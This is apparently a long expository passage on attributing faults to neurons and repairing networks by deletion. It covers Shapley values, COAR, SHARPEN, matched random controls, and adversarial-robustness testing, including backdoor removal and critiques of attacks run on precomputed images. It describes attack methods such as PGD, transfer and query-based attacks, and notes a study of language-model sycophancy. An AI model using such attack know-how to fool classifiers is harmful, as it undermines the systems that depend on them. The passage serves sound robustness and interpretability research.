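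One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because, for Inception-v3, the Shapley calculation used 25,000 images and the conductance calculation used only 100, or one for every ten ImageNet classes. Ghorbani and Zou replied that the original conductance paper also used 100 images and that the two calculations took about the same amount of computation. They then reran conductance with 200 images and found little change. In the rerun, 57 deletions brought Inception-v3 down to chance, and accuracy on the faces was 88.5%.

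The rerun does not fully answer the objection, because 200 images still leave out most of the 1,000 classes. The carousel experiment is better evidence, because both methods used 25 images and the gap between them was as wide as in any other experiment.

The reviewer had a stronger case on computing time, noting that the method of Shrikumar and colleagues computes conductance much faster. Ghorbani and Zou scored each filter separately, and reported that conductance took 19 hours and about 46 million gradient calculations. But one backward pass gives the gradients for every filter, so 100 images with 50 steps each should need only about 5,000 passes. Shapley values found better filters to delete, but they required far more computation relative to conductance than the paper implies.

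Part of the advantage of Shapley values over conductance probably comes from how closely they match the test. Ghorbani and Zou computed them for the same measure they wanted to change, using the same kind of ablation as in the final test. Conductance measures a neuron's contribution to the output score on individual images, and a neuron can contribute a lot to that score without changing whether the classifier's answer is right.

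### COAR

Shah and colleagues also score units by deleting them in combination, but they want the scores to predict what the network will do after any given set of deletions. In the first of its two stages, their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates a random subset of the units, such as 5%, records the network's output on each image, and repeats this with tens of thousands of other subsets. The output is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the network is right.

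The second stage fits a linear regression for each image:

predicted margin = b + Σ wᵢ,

where the sum runs over the units left intact. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of unit i for that image. It is roughly the difference between the average margin in the runs that kept the unit and the average margin in the runs that deleted it. A unit with a positive weight helps the network classify the image correctly, and a unit with a negative weight makes this harder.

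Shah and colleagues tested the scores on random subsets that the regression had not used. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 5% of filters deleted, the correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65. Leave-one-out was the best of the four alternatives they tried, with 0.34, and conductance had a low correlation in all three of their image networks. Judging roughly by the squared correlations, COAR's scores account for about 42% of the variation in the margin from one subset to another, and leave-one-out scores for about 12%.

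For the ResNet-50, COAR used 100,000 random subsets and leave-one-out used 22,720 deletions. COAR still did better with only 20,000 subsets, so extra computation doesn't fully explain its advantage. The test also suits COAR because it removes the same share of filters as COAR's scoring did, whereas leave-one-out scores each filter with all the others in place. The advantage may be smaller for a repair that deletes only a few filters.

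COAR has the same trouble with redundancy as the Shapley value. With 5% of the units missing, A's weight in the example would be about 40 × 0.05 = 2, while C's would be 20. This happens because COAR's linear form gives each unit one effect, regardless of which others are missing. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that summing scores this way leaves out the relationships between components. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues for adding terms for the joint effects of several components. The number of terms makes this difficult, since a network with 22,720 filters has about 258 million pairs.

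### From scores to a list of deletions

COAR produces a score for each unit on each image, so it needs a rule for choosing which units to delete. Shah and colleagues take a set of target examples, whose outputs they want to change, and a set of reference examples, whose outputs should stay the same. For each unit they compute a t-statistic, a standard measure of how clearly two averages differ:

t = (mean weight on targets − mean weight on references) / √(σ²_T/n_T + σ²_R/n_R),

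where σ² is the variance of the weights within each set and n is the number of examples. To raise performance on the targets, they delete the k units with the most negative t. To lower it, they delete those with the most positive. They used this rule to remove backdoors, to make a network forget a class, and to raise accuracy on weak groups.

The rule has a weakness. Suppose there are 20 target and 20 reference examples, and the weights in each set have a standard deviation of 0.4.

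| Unit | Mean weight on targets | Mean weight on references | t | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.3 | 0 | −2.4 | Helps the targets only |
| Q | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | Helps both |
| R | 0 | 0.3 | −2.4 | Harms the references only |

P is the kind of unit the researcher wants. Deleting R does nothing for the targets and makes the network worse on everything else, but R has the same t-statistic as P because the rule uses only the difference between the two averages. A researcher could exclude units like R by also requiring the mean weight on the reference examples to be close to zero. Otherwise, the researcher can only find the damage by checking other behaviour on validation data.

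### Later scores and their deletion tests

Dixit and colleagues extended Shapley values to outputs with many parts, so that a unit can get a separate score for each pixel of a generated picture. They also scored the 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. An expert is a large block of the network that processes only some of the words. They scored the experts on simple arithmetic problems, sampling 1,000 random orders, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. They then deleted experts and tested the model on a separate set of school mathematics problems. Deleting a single high-scoring expert reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the 70 lowest scorers, and deleting the top 40 reduced it to zero.

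In their digit classifiers, the concentration of responsibility in a few neurons depended partly on training. Deleting the top 40 of 200 neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without it. One network may therefore have a short list of responsible neurons while another that performs the same task equally well does not.

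Leave-one-out remains in use because it is simple. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) applied it to all 448 attention heads of a language model that tended to answer from the names in its prompt even after the researchers swapped those names around. The ten highest-scoring heads accounted for 29% of the total positive effect, and deleting them reduced the rate of such answers from 75.0% to 66.9%. The top 20 accounted for 44%, but deleting all of them reduced the rate only to 65.0%. The intervals around these figures are wide, but the single-deletion scores seem to have overstated how much further deleting the second ten would reduce the rate.

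Scores not based on deletion can badly mispredict its effects. *reward-lens* (2026) studied reward models, which grade the answers of other language models. It scored 64 components by how much each one adds directly to the final grade, then replaced each component's output and measured how much the grade changed. In one test, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.125. In another model, the three highest direct contributions came from the last three layers, while the three components with the largest effects when replaced were all in the first two. An early component can add almost nothing directly to the grade and still have a large effect on it, because every later layer works from its output.

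A score may also measure something other than responsibility. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) ranked the 324 attention heads of a model of gene activity by how well they reflected known links between genes. Deleting the top 50 lowered the model's performance from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant, whereas deleting 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) used Shapley values, but calculated them for a separate classifier trained to detect stereotypes from a language model's activations. A neuron can be very useful to that classifier without helping the language model produce stereotypes. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) ranks neurons by how much their outputs change when the researchers disturb the input, which does not show whether the rest of the network uses those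 outputs.

New scores do not always perform well in deletion tests. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) combined two measures of an attention head's importance and deleted the six heads that ranked highest. For heads linked to correct positive answers, deletions based on the combined score did more damage than those based on either measure alone. For heads linked to correct negative answers, deletions based on one of the two measures alone did more damage. When the six heads that the combined score had linked to correct negatives were deleted, the classifier lost 138 correct positives and only 9 correct negatives.

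Once a method has narrowed the search to a few units, it can measure their effects directly instead of estimating them. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) first scored each attention head by the damage that deleting it did to a target task, minus the largest damage to any other task. This is stricter than averaging over the other tasks, because serious harm to even one of them lowers the score. The researchers then tested all 31 possible combinations of the five highest-scoring heads. They measured each head's effect alone, its effect when the other four were already deleted, and its Shapley-style contribution within the group, as well as how far the combined effects departed from a simple sum.

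## Targeted deletion compared with random deletion

An attribution score is useful only if deleting the highest-scoring units changes the classifier's behaviour more than deleting random units. Overall accuracy is the easiest behaviour to test. In Inception-v3, deleting the 20 filters that Ghorbani and Zou scored highest, out of 17,216, reduced accuracy from 74% to 8%. Deleting 20 random filters did not change it.

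Ghorbani and Zou also deleted filters one after another in 100 random orders. Inception-v3 stopped working after roughly 1,700 deletions, compared with 30 when they deleted the highest-scoring filters first. SqueezeNet, their face classifier, kept working until they had deleted about 20% of its filters.

The images that each critical filter responds to most strongly indicate what it detects. In Inception-v3, filters in the early layers responded to simple properties, such as white against black or vertical stripes against smooth surfaces. Filters in later layers responded to how colourful or crowded the image was. The 100 highest-scoring filters were more common in the early layers, which makes sense because all later computation depends on those layers. In SqueezeNet, the important filters responded to background colour, skin colour, the angle of the face and the amount of hair. Training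 SqueezeNet with dropout made it more robust to losing its top filters, but deleting the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

### SHARPEN

These deletions show that the scores can find filters a network needs. A repair has to find the units behind a fault, and Sun and colleagues compared informed and random choices for three kinds of fault. They tuned the chosen units' weights instead of deleting them. Their method, SHARPEN, has four steps:

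1. Use Deep SHAP to estimate how much each unit contributes to the output, once in a faulty state and once in a clean one.
2. Average the absolute differences between the two states within each layer, and keep the layers where the average is largest.
3. Within those layers, keep the K units with the largest absolute differences.
4. Search for better weights for those units with an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES. It tries a batch of random changes, shifts its next batch towards the changes that worked best, and repeats.

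For a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, the two states are the network after the attack and the network before it, given the same image. The search in step 4 minimises a weighted sum of the remaining fault, the loss of clean accuracy, the distance between the network's activations and normal ones, and the size of the weight changes. In one backdoor test, results were best with K = 20 and got worse as K increased further.

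Because step 3 uses absolute differences, a high score shows that a unit's contribution changed, but not in which direction. The unit may now push towards the wrong answer, or it may have stopped supporting the right one. Deleting the unit could help only in the first case, whereas the search can increase or decrease the weights.

Sun and colleagues ran the same search on random units and on the lowest-scoring units to check that the choice of units mattered. The table gives the change in each fault, with the change in ordinary accuracy in brackets.

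| Fault | Top-ranked units | Random units | Bottom-ranked units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | −99.12% (−0.60%) | −0.51% (−1.53%) | −0.05% (−0.14%) |
| Attack success, CIFAR-10 | −95.00% (−0.66%) | −0.48% (−0.66%) | −0.66% (−0.06%) |
| Unfairness by race, Census data | −90.80% (−2.37%) | −36.36% (−1.54%) | −16.67% (−3.05%) |

These are proportional changes from a starting attack success rate of 80%, so tuning the top-ranked units reduced the rate to about 4%, while tuning random units left it at 79.6%. Both reduced clean accuracy by the same amount, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the difference. In one respect this is stronger evidence than a comparison of deletions would be, because even the best changes the search found for the random units barely reduced attack success.

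Sun and colleagues suggest that bottom-ranked units matter more for normal performance than for the fault, since changing them can reduce accuracy without repairing anything. This fits the Census result, where tuning those units reduced accuracy the most, but in the other two tests it reduced accuracy the least.

Sun and colleagues made their adversarial images before the repair, using a simple one-step attack, and kept the ones that succeeded. The 95% reduction therefore applies only to images made for the old network. An adaptive attack on the repaired network could succeed much more often, and a comparison with random deletion can't rule that out.

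### Why random units reduced unfairness

Tuning random units reduced unfairness surprisingly well on the Census data, where the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It lowered unfairness by race from 0.174 to 0.111, while tuning the top-ranked units lowered it to 0.016.

Part of the reason is probably the measure. Sun and colleagues define unfairness as the KL divergence between the predictions for two groups:

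D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p and q are the shares of the two groups that receive a given prediction, and the sum runs over the possible predictions. D is zero when both groups receive the same mix of predictions, whether or not those predictions are right.

Suppose a network predicts a high income for 30% of one group and 15% of another. Then D = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.85) = 0.072. If the search makes the network a third less likely to predict a high income for either group, the shares become 20% and 10%, and D falls by 38%, to 0.044, although one group is still twice as likely as the other to get the favourable prediction. The network's accuracy might hardly change if the people who lost that prediction were borderline cases that it got right only about half the time.

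Almost any unit that influences the final score could produce a shift like this. Stopping an attack, by contrast, requires changing the answers on particular images and leaving the rest alone. The Census classifier is also a simple six-layer fully connected network, so a few random units are probably a larger share of it than of VGG13, the image classifier in the other two tests, which has nearly 3,000 filters. Luck may also have contributed, because Sun and colleagues report only one result for each choice of units, and a second random draw might have reduced unfairness by much more or much less than 36%.

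Deletion can shift predictions in the same way. In a gender classifier, deleting a filter that pushes predictions towards "man" will raise accuracy on women in every group and lower it on men. A random comparison is therefore even more important for a fairness repair than for a robustness repair.

### Why uniform random deletion is a weak comparison

Most filters in a large network matter little on their own. If 30 of Inception-v3's filters are critical, a random draw of 20 has only a 3.4% chance of including any of them. A score can therefore beat random deletion just by favouring filters that affect the network's output, even if those filters have little to do with the behaviour under study.

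In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched language models for "keystone" neurons, which activate strongly on four very different prompts. They define a neuron as a row or column of one of the model's weight matrices. Deleting 90 keystone neurons, or 0.0072% of the total, reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores to zero on four benchmarks, while deleting 90 neurons at random barely changed the scores.

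They then tried a much cruder criterion, deleting the neurons with the largest weights. The table shows the results for another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a set of mathematics problems.

| Neurons deleted | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Random | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Largest weights | 45.2% | 10.8% |
| Keystone | 0% | 0% |

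Selecting neurons by weight size ignores what they do, but if someone had proposed it as a way to find "mathematics neurons", comparing it with random deletion would have made it look successful.

A model that scores zero, as in the bottom row, has probably stopped giving usable answers, because guessing on a four-option test would score 25%. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the keystone neurons reduced all four scores to zero but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, only from 15.7 to 19.5. Random deletion raised it to 17.2, so the two deletions differed much less in perplexity than in benchmark scores.

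### Matched controls

A stronger control is a random set that resembles the targeted set in everything except the score. Layer is the obvious property to match. If six of the top ten filters are in the second layer, the control should include six other filters from that layer. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from which layers the filters are in rather than which filters were chosen, since deleting a filter near the input can do a lot of damage just because much of the network depends on it.

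Pruning researchers ran into this problem earlier. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) kept the number of connections that a pruning method had chosen in each layer but shuffled their positions. A later paper, *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021), reports that this did not affect accuracy for methods that prune before training. Only the fraction removed from each layer mattered, so choosing individual weights had added nothing. In contrast, *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) found that shuffling hurt a method that prunes small weights after training, even when it removed far fewer of them. The choice of individual weights can therefore matter in a trained network, but a deletion study still has to show that its own choice of neurons matters.

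The control weights can also be matched to the targeted weights by size. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a study of language models' tendency to agree with their users, set 1,000 targeted weights to zero. For the control, the researchers sorted the weights in each matrix into ten bins by size and drew as many other weights from each bin as the targeted set contained.

Researchers can also match the random deletion to the targeted one by how much activation each removes from the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) did this for features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from a language model's activations. The researchers added random features to the control set until deleting it removed about as much activation as deleting the targeted set, so the control set could contain more or fewer features than the targeted set.

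The property used to match the control heads can change the conclusion. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), deleting one attention head of a language model did 2.8 times as much damage as deleting heads with similar activation sizes, but only 1.2 times as much as deleting heads with output weights of similar size. The head could still be important, because large output weights may be how it influences the rest of the model. A control matched for weight size shows whether a score adds information beyond weight size, but it can hide a real effect that is correlated with weight size.

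To evaluate a repair, it is most useful to compare targeted and random deletions that cause the same loss of clean accuracy. Suppose a targeted deletion reduces attack success from 90% to 30% and clean accuracy from 80% to 70%. A researcher could delete random filters until clean accuracy reaches 70%, then test the network on the same adversarial images. If attack success is still 85%, the targeted filters had a special role in the attack. If it is 35%, most of the improvement came from general damage, which can disrupt the attacker's calculated changes to the images as well as the network's normal classification.

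A random control matched on damage will usually contain many more units than the targeted set. In Ghorbani and Zou's robustness repair, deleting 16 targeted filters lowered clean accuracy by seven points, while deleting 20 random ones did not lower it at all. No random set is likely to match both the number of filters and the damage, so a thorough study would use two controls, one matched on each.

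### How many random draws

One random set is not enough, because the effects of random deletion are very uneven. In the Inception-v3 example, about 97 of every 100 random sets would contain none of the 30 critical filters, and the other three would usually contain one. A researcher who drew five sets would have an 84% chance of drawing no critical filters, and in that case would underestimate how much damage random deletion can do.

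Random deletion can also do more damage than targeted deletion. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compared removing the attention layers from a small language model with removing randomly chosen layers, using five random draws. On average, perplexity was about 66 times as high after random removal as after removal of the attention layers. But the random results varied widely because some draws included critical early layers, so the average depended heavily on a few draws.

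It is safer to report where the targeted result falls among the random ones. The usual p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets).

With five random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 17%, however well the targeted deletion works. With 200 sets, it is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied neurons that respond to particular pieces of Python code, such as a loop. Wilam deleted the 5% of the model's 147,456 neurons that responded most strongly to each piece, and compared the effect with that of deleting 200 random sets. For 14 of 16 pieces, the targeted deletion hurt the model's predictions more than the average random deletion did. This is a weaker result than doing more damage than nearly all of the random sets, and Wilam did not measure the differences against the spread of the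 random results, where a few sets did far more damage than the rest.

### Chance gains from search

Random deletion can also look like a successful repair if a researcher tries enough edits and reports the best. Suppose a network's true accuracy on some group is 50%, and the researcher measures it on 50 images. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. If 100 useless edits had independent scores, the best would be, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, an apparent gain of about 18 points.

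Researchers test every edit on the same 50 images instead of drawing a fresh set for each, so the scores are not independent. Most of the answers don't change, because the network still gets an easily recognised image right after nearly any small edit. Only the answers that change can make one edit score better than another.

If a two-class network gets 25 of the 50 images right and a useless edit changes each answer with probability q, the standard deviation of the edit's apparent gain in accuracy is √(q(1 − q)/50).

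| Test images and changed answers | Standard deviation of the gain | Best of 100 useless edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh images for every edit | 7.1 points | 18 points |
| Same images, 10% of answers change | 4.2 points | 11 points |
| Same images, 2% of answers change | 2.0 points | 5 points |

Even the lower rows are probably too high for most searches, since they assume that each edit changes the classifier's answers independently of the other edits. Deleting the top 20 units is nearly the same edit as deleting the top 21, and even different edits tend to change the answers on the same borderline images. Both effects make the 100 results more alike than independent results would be, so the best one exceeds the average by less.

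Still, a gain of five points on 50 images means little if it is the best of 100 attempts. Testing the best edit on new images removes the bias from selecting it. A researcher who also wants to know whether the scores helped should try deleting 100 random sets of neurons, choose the best set on the same validation images, and test it on the same new images.

Search alone is unlikely to explain the largest published gains. Ghorbani and Zou's fairness repair raised accuracy on Black women's faces by 27 points, well above even the 18 points in the table. They scored the filters on half of the balanced face dataset and measured the result on the other half. Their test does not rule out that deleting random filters would also have raised accuracy on women, by shifting the classifier's answers towards "woman".

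### Controls in published studies

The studies that repaired image classifiers by deletion have the weakest controls.

| Study | What it changed | Random comparison | Matched for | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and Zou, overall accuracy | Deleted filters | Yes | Number | 100 orders |
| Ghorbani and Zou, robustness and fairness | Deleted filters | No | – | None |
| Shah and colleagues, all repairs | Deleted filters or matrix rows | No | – | None |
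| Sun and colleagues | Tuned weights | Yes | Number | One result given |
| Ji and colleagues | Deleted neurons | Yes | Number, type of matrix | One result given |
| Wilam | Deleted neurons | Yes | Number | 200 |
| *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* | Deleted weights | Yes | Number, matrix, weight size | One per model |
| *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* | Deleted features | Yes | Activation removed | More than one |

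None of them set out to match the loss of clean accuracy, though Sun and colleagues' adversarial test happened to do so.

Ji and colleagues ran the widest range of checks. Deleting random neurons from any single type of weight matrix had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the type of matrix doesn't explain why the model collapsed when they deleted its keystone neurons. They had to delete about 10% of all neurons (144,064) at random before every benchmark score fell to zero. The scores also fell to zero when they froze the keystone neurons at their average activations instead of zeroing them, so zeroing itself is unlikely to have caused the collapse.

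Ghorbani and Zou compared their repairs with deletions based on conductance, which is a harder test than random deletion because conductance also favours active filters. This comparison shows which score works better, but not how much of the improvement any deletion with the same loss of accuracy would have produced. Shah and colleagues measured how much random deletion reduces overall accuracy, but did not report its effect on the weak groups, backdoors or misleading labels they were trying to repair.

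The missing comparison would take little extra computation. Testing 100 random sets of filters on Ghorbani and Zou's 25,000 test images would take about 19,500 passes through Inception-v3, at 128 images per pass, while scoring the filters took up to 4.5 million passes.

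## Deleting neurons to reduce adversarial vulnerability

Ghorbani and Zou deleted 16 of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters, which stopped an attack that had worked almost every time. This result is limited because the attacker wanted one particular wrong label for each image and had computed the adversarial images before the deletion.

### The Inception-v3 experiment

Ghorbani and Zou attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each ImageNet image, they chose a class at random, then altered the image to make the network predict that class. Each colour value could change by up to 16/255. The attack took 30 steps of 0.8/255 each, enough to reach that limit. It succeeded on nearly every image against the intact network.

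They scored the filters by attack success minus clean accuracy. Because Shapley values are additive, the score of filter i is

φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(C),

where A is the attack success rate and C is clean accuracy. A filter therefore loses a point of its score for every point it contributes to clean accuracy. Here are three invented filters, with contributions in percentage points:

| Filter | Contribution to attack success | Contribution to clean accuracy | Score |
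|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| G | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| H | 0 | −3 | 3 |

Ranking filters by attack success alone would put F first, but deleting F would greatly reduce clean accuracy. The combined measure selects G and H instead. H has nothing to do with the attack and only makes the network worse on ordinary images. Deleting H does no harm, but its selection shows that a filter can score highly even if the attack doesn't use it.

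The measure gives equal weight to a point of attack success and a point of clean accuracy. A researcher who cared more about clean accuracy could subtract 2C instead of C, which would lower F's score to −3.

Deleting the 16 highest-scoring filters reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%, so the subtraction only partly protected it. Still, the ranking was quite different from the ranking for overall accuracy (rank correlation 0.3), where deleting the top 20 filters had reduced accuracy to 8%.

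### Missing the attacker's label

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would match the attacker's label 0.1% of the time. The deletion therefore removed almost all of the attacker's control over which label the network gave. The labels could still be wrong, as in the invented repair that turned "airplane" into "frog". Any wrong label would satisfy many attackers, such as someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter.

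Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly, is the more informative figure. Ghorbani and Zou plotted this too, and they say the edited network recognises "a large portion" of the attacked images. That suggests a real recovery on these particular images, but they give no number in the text.

### The dispute over precomputed images

Two reviewers of Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked whether the adversarial images were made before the deletion or by rerunning the attack on the edited network. One wrote that the result was "much less surprising" if the images were made before the deletion. The other asked how deletion could count as a repair if running PGD again would still fool the network, and wanted to see improved robustness against at least one attack run from scratch.

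For example, suppose the wrong class's lead over the right one is −1 + 3a + 2b, where a and b are the amounts by which an attacker raises the responses of filters A and B. The attacker can raise only one of them, by 1. Against the intact network he raises A, and the wrong class leads by 2. If someone then deletes A, the same image no longer works, and the right class leads by 1. But if the attacker recomputes the image for the edited network, he raises B instead, and the wrong class leads by 1. Testing only the old image would therefore make A seem to account for the whole vulnerability.

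Ghorbani and Zou concede that deletion "is not an effective defense method against white box attacks", meaning attacks by someone who has the network's weights. They don't report how often a new attack on the edited network succeeds, so the rate could be nearly 100% again or much lower. Measuring it would have taken little work, because PGD runs unchanged on the edited network. Attacking 25,000 test images in batches of 128, with 30 steps each, takes about 5,900 forward and backward passes, compared with up to 4.5 million forward passes for scoring the filters.

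An attacker who has a copy of the edited network can use its gradients to find the remaining weaknesses without knowing which neurons were deleted. The submitted version of the paper, which one of the reviewers quotes, therefore overstated what an attacker needs when it argued that a new attack would require an adversary "who knows exactly which few neurons are zeroed out". The repair works against an attacker who has only the original weights and does not know about the edit. Even that attacker could prepare for it by computing images that fool many copies of the network with different filters missing.

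Ghorbani and Zou defended the method mainly by arguing that in many applications attackers have no access to the weights. To imitate such black-box attackers, they used transfer attacks, computing adversarial images on networks with other architectures and trying them on Inception-v3. They report that the success rate of these attacks fell by 37% on average after the deletion.

The 37% change is hard to interpret because the paper does not report the initial success rate or specify whether the change is relative or in percentage points.

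| Success rate before deletion | After a 37% proportional fall | After a fall of 37 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56.7% | 53% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 13% |
| 10% | 6.3% | Impossible |

The attack in the first row still works more than half the time on either reading, and the one in the last row had little success to begin with. They also don't name the architectures or say how many there were, and an average could hide one source whose images worked as well as before. It is also unclear whether success meant producing the attacker's chosen label or any wrong label.

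The reviewer who had asked for a fresh attack was not satisfied with the reply. The reviewer pointed out that a black-box attacker cannot see the network's weights but normally can see its answers. The attacker can therefore alter an image slightly, submit it, see how the answer changes, and keep the alterations that help. Such query-based attacks adjust to the edited network automatically. Ghorbani and Zou did not seem to have run any on it, so the reviewer called the black-box claim "potentially misleading". The objection seems right, because images from other architectures test only the weakest kind of black-box attacker, one who gets no feedback.

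### Old images against fresh ones

In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) show how much difference recomputing an attack can make. They removed the least important 10% of filters from ResNet56, a CIFAR-10 network, and retrained the rest on ordinary images. They then attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the network's error. The table shows accuracy on the attacked images for each network used to compute them.

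| Images computed on | Intact ResNet56 | Pruned ResNet56 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact ResNet56 | 21.60% | 32.73% |
| Pruned ResNet56 | 33.91% | 25.28% |
| MobileNetV2 (a different architecture) | 70.28% | 70.25% |

Pruning seems to improve accuracy by 11 points on adversarial images computed for the intact network. When the attacker recomputes the images for the pruned network, the improvement shrinks to 3.7 points, so about two-thirds of it came from using out-of-date images. In the second row, the intact network does much better than the pruned one on images computed for the pruned one, even though nothing was done to defend it.

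In the bottom row, which is relevant to Ghorbani and Zou's 37%, pruning made no difference against adversarial images from a different architecture. The two studies are not closely comparable, since Jordao and Pedrini removed unimportant filters and retrained, but their result shows that changing a network does not automatically make it more resistant to transfer attacks.

In another experiment, they deleted filters one at a time without retraining and tested each edited network with FGSM. For about 8% of the filters, deletion increased robustness by at least a small amount without reducing clean accuracy. When they allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to one point, the share rose to 80%. With so many filters passing this test, a pass does not show that a filter is responsible for the vulnerability.

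FGSM is also a weak attack because it takes only one step. A deletion can make the direction of that step slightly less useful to the attacker without making wrong answers any harder to reach. An attack with several steps, such as PGD, could adjust the direction as it goes, so the remaining gain of 3.7 points might shrink further under PGD.

### Deleting the most sensitive features

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, also hoped to make networks more robust by deleting vulnerable neurons, and found that it did not work. They define a neuron's sensitivity by the smallest change in its output that would change the network's answer. This is easy to calculate for the features in the last layer before the output scores:

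Δ = (score of the correct class − score of a rival class) / (weight to the rival − weight to the correct class).

Suppose the correct class leads a rival by 3, and a feature has a weight of 0.5 to the rival and −0.1 to the correct class. Each unit increase in the feature's output narrows the gap by 0.6, so an increase of 5 closes it. If the weights differed by only 0.05, the output would have to rise by 60. A low Δ therefore means that the classification is sensitive to changes in that feature.

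Attackers can exploit sensitive features. Suri and Evans computed adversarial images designed to change just one feature by the required amount. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, targeting the most sensitive feature for each image succeeded 34.1% of the time. When they tried the 16 most sensitive features in turn and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 99.9%, the same as ordinary PGD.

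Deleting the most sensitive 20% of features reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Suri and Evans report that no amount of such pruning improved robustness while preserving any classification accuracy. Deleting nearly half of the features, starting from the least sensitive, made almost no difference to accuracy or robustness.

They suggest that redundancy may explain the harmless deletions, but some of these have a simpler explanation. The roughly 110 least sensitive of the 512 features in the last layer hardly varied between images, so they carried very little information.

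Suri and Evans do not say which network the 20% result comes from, only that normally and adversarially trained networks showed the same trend. It probably comes from an adversarially trained one, because PGD fooled the normally trained CIFAR-10 network on at least 97.8% of images, so that network's robustness could hardly have fallen by another 3 points. They also do not say whether they recomputed the attack after pruning. This matters little for their conclusion, because reusing adversarial images from before pruning would have made the pruned network look more robust than it was, and they still measured a drop in robustness.

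At first sight this contradicts Ghorbani and Zou, but the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Ghorbani and Zou | Suri and Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Filters throughout the network | Features in the last layer |
| Number deleted | 16 of 17,216 (0.09%) | 20% of the layer |
| Score | Contribution to the attack minus contribution to clean accuracy | Smallest change in output that changes the answer |
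| Attacker's aim | One chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Attack after deletion | Images from before the deletion | Not stated |
| Clean accuracy | Down 7 points | Down 9 points |
| Attack result | Success down from nearly 100% to 0.1% | Robustness down 3 points |

Much of the difference comes from the scores. For a given image and rival class, the gap in the formula for Δ is the same for every feature, so the ranking depends only on the output weights. Large weights give a feature a lot of influence over the answer, which helps an attacker but helps just as much in classifying ordinary images. Ghorbani and Zou, unlike Suri and Evans, subtract a feature's usefulness on ordinary images. Sensitivity also leaves out how far an attacker can move the feature by changing pixels. A feature that would fool the network if it rose by 5 is harmless if no permitted change to the image raises it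 by more than 1.

The effect of deletion also depends on the layer. Deleting an early filter changes the input to every later layer, which can easily make an adversarial image computed for the original network fail. Deleting a fifth of the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and the attacker can still manipulate about 400 other features.

The results are therefore compatible. Ghorbani and Zou showed that one set of adversarial images depended on a few filters. Suri and Evans showed that removing the features with the most influence on the answer does not make a network harder to fool. Neither experiment measured how well Inception-v3 without its 16 filters would resist a new attack.

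### How to run an adaptive test

For a permanent deletion, a reasonable adaptive test has five steps:

1. Delete the units and fix the edited network.
2. Run PGD on it with many steps, from several random starting points.
3. Repeat the attack with a different objective.
4. Add images computed on the original network, and an attack that uses only the edited network's answers.
5. Count an image as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

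*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) illustrates the need for the third step. Fine-tuning image classifiers while masking certain input pixels greatly improved their robustness against attacks that maximise cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error. But the same networks could remain vulnerable to an attack that maximised a different function of the output scores. Deleting neurons could also appear to improve robustness if the networks were tested only against cross-entropy attacks.

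The fourth step can reveal gradient masking, in which the usual method of finding image changes that fool the network no longer works well, even though the network is no harder to fool. An attacker who has the edited network should do at least as well as one who has only the original. If he does worse, the edited network's gradients are probably misleading him.

### The defeat of stochastic activation pruning

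The best-known example involves deletion without retraining, though the deletion is random. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed removing a different random set of neuron outputs each time the network classifies an image. In each layer, the method makes r random draws, and the chance of drawing output j is its share of the layer's total activation:

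pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|.

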